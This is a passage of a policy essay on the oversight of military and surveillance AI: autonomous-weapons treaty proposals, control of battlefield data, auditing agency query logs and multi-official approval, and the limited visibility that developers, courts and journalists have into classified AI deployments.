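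The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty could allow a drone that attacks only tanks in an area without civilians. The ban on targeting people would cover the most dangerous way a ruler could use these weapons to frighten his own population. However, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons applies to armed conflicts and excludes riots and similar unrest, so a new protocol under it would probably not stop him from using them against protesters. Human rights law and domestic law would have to do that.

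### Who controls battlefield data?

Restrictions on weapons barely cover the footage that developers use to build them. Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, propose that governments treat battlefield data as a "club good". Many developers can use the same recording without using it up, but its holder can deny access. Defence ministries would collect the data and decide who could use it.

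Private companies now hold much of this data, which can make an army dependent on one supplier. For instance, a drone company may have the only detailed logs of how its aircraft behaved under jamming. Kot and colleagues reviewed policies from NATO and a group of Western countries, and found that only Germany, Britain and the United States had published policies that gave them some control over battlefield data. Only the American policies covered its use to develop AI, and disputes over intellectual property have severely weakened them.

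Ukraine already runs something like this club with its drone footage. Kot and colleagues hope better data will make military AI more reliable and easier for people to control. Their proposal would also give a ministry more power over its contractors. It would do less to protect civilians in the footage from the ministry, unless the club's rules restricted what the ministry could search for.

### Checking a secret system

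People often cannot tell whether an agency has broken these rules. If prosecutors use unlawfully obtained records against someone, a judge can exclude them from the trial. But an official who uses such records to put someone on a watchlist may never have to show them to a court, and the person listed may be unable to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

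An inspector could check query logs. Software can record who ran each search, when, for what stated reason, and whose records it read. Recording whose records were read matters a great deal with language models. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who asks which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement. The model may read a million people's files to answer that single query, but a log that counted only queries would make it look no more intrusive than a search for one address.

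Inspectors could check a random sample of the log instead of reading all of it. Suppose an agency runs 200,000 searches a year and one in 200 is improper. A random sample of 600 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one improper search. The inspectors would still have to recognise it, which is harder if the analyst entered a false reason. They would also need protection from the people they inspect. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

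A rule could require several people to approve a sensitive search, which would restore some of the opportunities for refusal that automation removes. If three officials each have a 30 per cent chance of rejecting an improper request, and decide independently, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one will reject it. That chance could fall almost to zero if the head of the agency picks all three for their loyalty. The rule would protect people better if the officials answered to different institutions, such as the agency, a court and an inspector's office.

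Approval also takes time. In the earlier example of a search for 3,000 dangerous people, software flagged about 303,000 names. If three officials each spent five minutes reviewing each name, the work would occupy 38 people for a year. At 20 seconds per review, two or three people could do it in that time, but they would probably approve nearly everything.

Approval is harder still for weapons, because nobody can approve the actions of a drone that has lost its radio link. Before launch, a commander could instead approve limits on where the drone may search, for how long and for what kind of target. Investigators could check afterwards whether it stayed within those limits, if its records survived.

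Everyone who might inspect a classified AI system lacks some of the information they would need. ABC News reports that government lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. The developer understands the model better but may not see how the military uses it. For example, the version of Claude supplied to the Pentagon recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Journalists have even less information. The Intercept had to sue to obtain contract records used in its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

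Congressional committees and judges can examine classified programmes, but they would need technical staff with security clearance, a copy of the model to test and the full query logs. A Senate bill would partly address this by requiring large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents. If those suppliers can see as little as Anthropic could, they can report only what the Pentagon tells them.
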